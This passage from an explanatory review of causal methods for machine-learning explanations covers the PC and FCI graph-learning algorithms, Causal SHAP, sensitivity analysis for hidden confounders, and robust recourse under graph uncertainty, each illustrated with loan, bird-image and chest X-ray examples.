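3. Look for three variables in a row, A – B – C, with no line between A and C. If A and C became independent without holding B fixed, B must be a collider, so point both arrows at B.
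4. Add any further arrows that follow from these.

In the breakfast example, carbohydrates and diabetes are independent, so the algorithm removes the line between them. It found this without holding the glucose reading fixed, so glucose is a collider and both arrows point to it. This recovers the whole graph from three columns of data.

The algorithm assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data corresponds to a missing arrow. If two influences happened to cancel out, the algorithm would remove a line that should stay. It also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. From the lender's records, it would produce a single line between education and income, with no arrowhead. That line could represent the graph in either the middle or the bottom row of the table, so the possible effects are 3 and 1, and neither candidate is the correct graph.

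### Learning a graph with hidden causes

Sani and colleagues wanted a method that allows for hidden common causes, because any list of named features in an image is likely to be incomplete. They show what can go wrong with a prediction of this form, where Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ are features and a, b and c are constants:

```
prediction = a × Z₁ × Z₃ + b × Z₁ + c × Z₂
```

Suppose Z₃ is missing from the list and Z₁ has its average value. A Shapley value that adjusts only for Z₂ gives Z₁ a score of zero. The correct score is −½ × a × the covariance of Z₁ and Z₃, which can be large.

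Their method has five steps:

1. Have people label each image with named features, such as wing shape.
2. Run the model on each image and record its prediction.
3. Apply an algorithm called FCI to the features and the prediction. It also starts with every pair connected and removes lines by testing for independence, but it has more kinds of edges and more complicated rules for drawing them.
4. Impose one piece of background knowledge, that the prediction doesn't influence the contents of the image.
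5. Look at the edge between each feature and the prediction.

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| feature → prediction | The feature influences the prediction |
| feature ↔ prediction | The feature doesn't influence the prediction, but a hidden cause affects both |
| feature o→ prediction | The feature may influence the prediction, but the data can't rule out a hidden common cause |

An auditor needs the recorded predictions but no access to the model itself.

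Their simulation used images containing circles, triangles, horizontal bars and vertical bars. Horizontal bars and circles both made triangles more likely. The researchers built a classifier that used only the two kinds of bars and was 77.9 percent accurate, then left horizontal bars off the list of features. FCI correctly found that vertical bars might influence the prediction and that triangles did not.

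Including circles in the data was necessary to rule out an influence of triangles on the prediction. Circles were associated with triangles but not with the prediction. If triangles had influenced the prediction, circles would have been associated with it too. The association between triangles and the prediction must therefore come from something not on the list.

The researchers also tried the method on two real classifiers. One sorted photographs of birds into nine groups with 86.6 percent accuracy. They ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data, which had 26 features, and counted how often each appeared as a cause or possible cause. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape appeared most consistently, while wing colour did not seem to matter.

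The other classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with 74.5 percent accuracy. The method most consistently identified collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lungs and infiltration as causes or possible causes, and all three are clinically relevant. Nobody knows what really causes either classifier's predictions, and the choice of images further weakens the X-ray test. The researchers used 120 images with pneumonia and 120 for which the radiologist had reported no findings. None of the seven findings therefore appeared in the comparison images, so this choice linked the findings to pneumonia and to each other.

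### Finding a model's direct causes from records

Finding the causes of a prediction is easier when the features are the model's own inputs, because no hidden variable can then cause both an input and the prediction. Chen and Bhatia prove that if every combination of input values can occur, a feature is a direct cause of the prediction exactly when the two remain dependent with all the other features held fixed. The condition about combinations is necessary because if two features always have the same value, as in an example by Janzing and colleagues, nobody could tell from a log of predictions which one the model uses.

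This test is rarely practical. With 100 other yes-or-no features, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to hold fixed, so almost no two records would match. Chen and Bhatia therefore look for conditions under which tests with fewer features are enough, and find two:

- the independences in the data match those of some causal graph exactly;
- the prediction depends on each direct cause whichever other features are held fixed.

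If either condition holds, the direct causes are the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative about the prediction, and existing algorithms can find that set. The XOR example from Heskes and colleagues violates both conditions. Neither input is informative on its own, so an algorithm that starts with simple tests would discard both.

They tested the algorithms on simulated systems with 100 variables and 100,000 records. When both conditions held, accuracy was 93 to 97 percent with seven direct causes and 85 to 90 percent with ten. When only the first condition was guaranteed, accuracy fell from 87 to 71 percent as the graphs became denser. These tests favoured the algorithms because the simulated data were designed to satisfy the assumptions.

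### Causal SHAP

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a learned graph with Shapley values. It uses PC to find the graph, then an algorithm called IDA to estimate the strength of each arrow. Where PC leaves a direction open, IDA calculates the effect under every possible graph, and Causal SHAP uses the average. For the effect of education on income, the lender's records would give 1 under one graph and 0 under the other, and the average of 0.5 is correct only by coincidence.

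The method then calculates causal Shapley values from the learned graph. Finally, it multiplies each feature's value by a weight and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the average:

```
weight of a feature = size of its total effect on the outcome
                      / sum of the sizes for all features
```

The weights are hard to justify, because causal Shapley values already reflect the size of each effect. Suppose a model outputs A + 2B, where A and B are unrelated, both average 0, and both equal 1 for the prediction being explained. A contributes 1 and B contributes 2, but Causal SHAP would give them 0.6 and 2.4.

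Weighting also increases the effect of errors in the graph. If we treat the loan score as the outcome, the applicant's education gets 1.5 points with the correct graph, 2.5 with the graph in the middle row of the table, and 0.18 with the one in the bottom row. Ordinary causal Shapley values vary less, from 2 to 0.43.

In one of Ng and colleagues' simulations, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also make people drink more coffee, which is harmless. The reference scores come from applying SHAP without the coffee feature.

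| Feature | Reference | Causal SHAP | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 5.35 | 3.24 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Coffee | none | 0.00 | 1.95 |

Causal SHAP comes closest to the reference scores and gives coffee a score of zero, which is correct as a description of what causes cancer. But Kernel SHAP uses marginal values, so its score of 1.95 for coffee suggests that the trained model did respond to the coffee entry. Causal SHAP gives zero to any feature without a path to the outcome in the learned graph, regardless of how the model uses that feature. It could therefore hide a model's reliance on a proxy, such as the neighbourhood variable that stood in for race in the interest-rate example. It would also give zero to an important feature if an independence test wrongly removed that feature's only path to the outcome.

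PC recovered the correct graph in both simulations, so they don't show how the method performs when PC makes a mistake. On real medical data, the researchers added features in order of importance and measured how well the model predicted. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 for irritable bowel syndrome and 0.6271 for colorectal cancer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best competing methods scored 0.8589 and 0.6263. These differences are much smaller than the variation of about 0.02 between runs. Features that predict well also do well on this test, whether or not they are causes.

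### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An analyst who can't choose between graphs can report the range of answers they allow, such as IDA's full list of possible effects instead of an average. This range differs from an ordinary margin of error, which shrinks as data accumulate. In the charts by Lee and colleagues for the coloured digits, the bars around conditional and causal Shapley values show estimation error, while those around counterfactual values show what would remain unknown even with perfect interventional data.

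Hidden common causes can make the range too wide to be useful. In the loan example, they can make the records compatible with any effect of education on the score, positive or negative. Sensitivity analysis deals with this by calculating how strong the hidden causes would have to be to change the conclusion.

Let d be the part of the association between education and income that comes from hidden common causes. Income rises by 1 per unit of education in the records, so education itself must add 1 − d:

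```
effect of education on the score = 1 + 2 × (1 − d) = 3 − 2d
```

If d is 0, the effect is 3, as in the middle row of the table. If d is 0.5, its true value, the effect is 2. An economist who believed prosperity accounts for between a quarter and three quarters of the association could report an effect between 1.5 and 2.5.

Some conclusions hold under much more confounding than others. Education would have no effect on the average score only if d were 1.5, which would mean that education reduces income and hidden causes more than make up for it. Few people would find that plausible. But the advice to raise education from 1 to 2 fails if d is even slightly above 0.5, because the applicant would then score less than 7. We can't determine d from the records, so its plausible range has to come from other sources, such as studies of people who received extra education by lottery.

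### Advice that works under several graphs

An adviser can also look for an action that succeeds whichever graph is right. Raising the loan applicant's education to 3 would be enough under all three graphs in the table, but this is twice the increase needed under the correct one. Raising income by 1 would also be enough under all three, and this is no more than the correct graph requires.

*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a search method. In its mortgage example, the data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but a slightly harder one that changes both savings and debt succeeds under both.

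The method starts with all the graphs that imply the same independences. For each graph, it fits flexible equations to the records and simulates how the person's features would respond to an action. Because the equations are uncertain, each simulation produces a range of scores. With an approval threshold of 0.5, an action passes under a graph if

```
average score − 2 × standard deviation of the score ≥ 0.5
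```

The strict version of the method searches for the easiest action that passes under every graph. A relaxed version requires the action to pass under only a chosen share of the graphs.

The table compares both versions with advice based on one graph chosen at random. Each cell shows how many of 1,000 simulated people received advice, then how many would have succeeded by following it.

| Simulation | One random graph | Every graph | 80 percent of graphs |
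|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features, 6 graphs | 945 / 557 | 906 / 896 | 925 / 882 |
| 10 features, 10 graphs | 683 / 367 | 548 / 507 | 688 / 349 |
| 20 features, 20 graphs | 433 / 181 | 341 / 251 | 436 / 184 |

The strict version helped more people than the random graph in all three simulations, although it gave advice to fewer. Among people who received advice from both, its actions took roughly 12 percent more effort than the random graph's with three features and 29 percent more with 20. The relaxed version's actions took no more effort than the random graph's with 20 features, but were hardly more successful. With 20 graphs, the relaxed version can recommend an action that fails under four of them, and one of those four may be the correct graph.

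Sometimes no action works under every graph. Li and colleagues tested this by adding candidate graphs in a setting with 20 features, only one of which people could change. With 15 graphs, the strict version found advice for all 100 people. With 18 graphs it found advice for 38 people, and with 20 graphs for none. In a more realistic loan simulation with eight graphs, where applicants couldn't change their savings directly, it advised only 19 of 1,000 people, and the advice worked for 17. Requiring success under only half of the graphs raised these numbers to 202 and 186. The relaxed version did much better here, so the choice between them depends on the available actions as well as the number of graphs.

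An analyst can also give more weight to the graphs that seem more plausible, but this is risky if a favored graph is wrong. In a separate test with 500 people, 205 received advice when the graphs had equal weights, and 162 of them would have succeeded. When the researchers deliberately gave 80 percent of the weight to a wrong graph that exaggerated the benefits of acting, 258 received advice, and only 38 of them would have succeeded.

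The method assumes that the features have no hidden common causes, so for the lender's records it would consider only the middle and bottom rows of the first table. If the applicant could change only their education, the strict version would recommend raising it to at least 3. This would work, because the true effect of education lies between the effects under the two candidate graphs. If d were greater than 1, the true effect would lie outside that range, and an applicant who raised their education to exactly 3 would be refused again.
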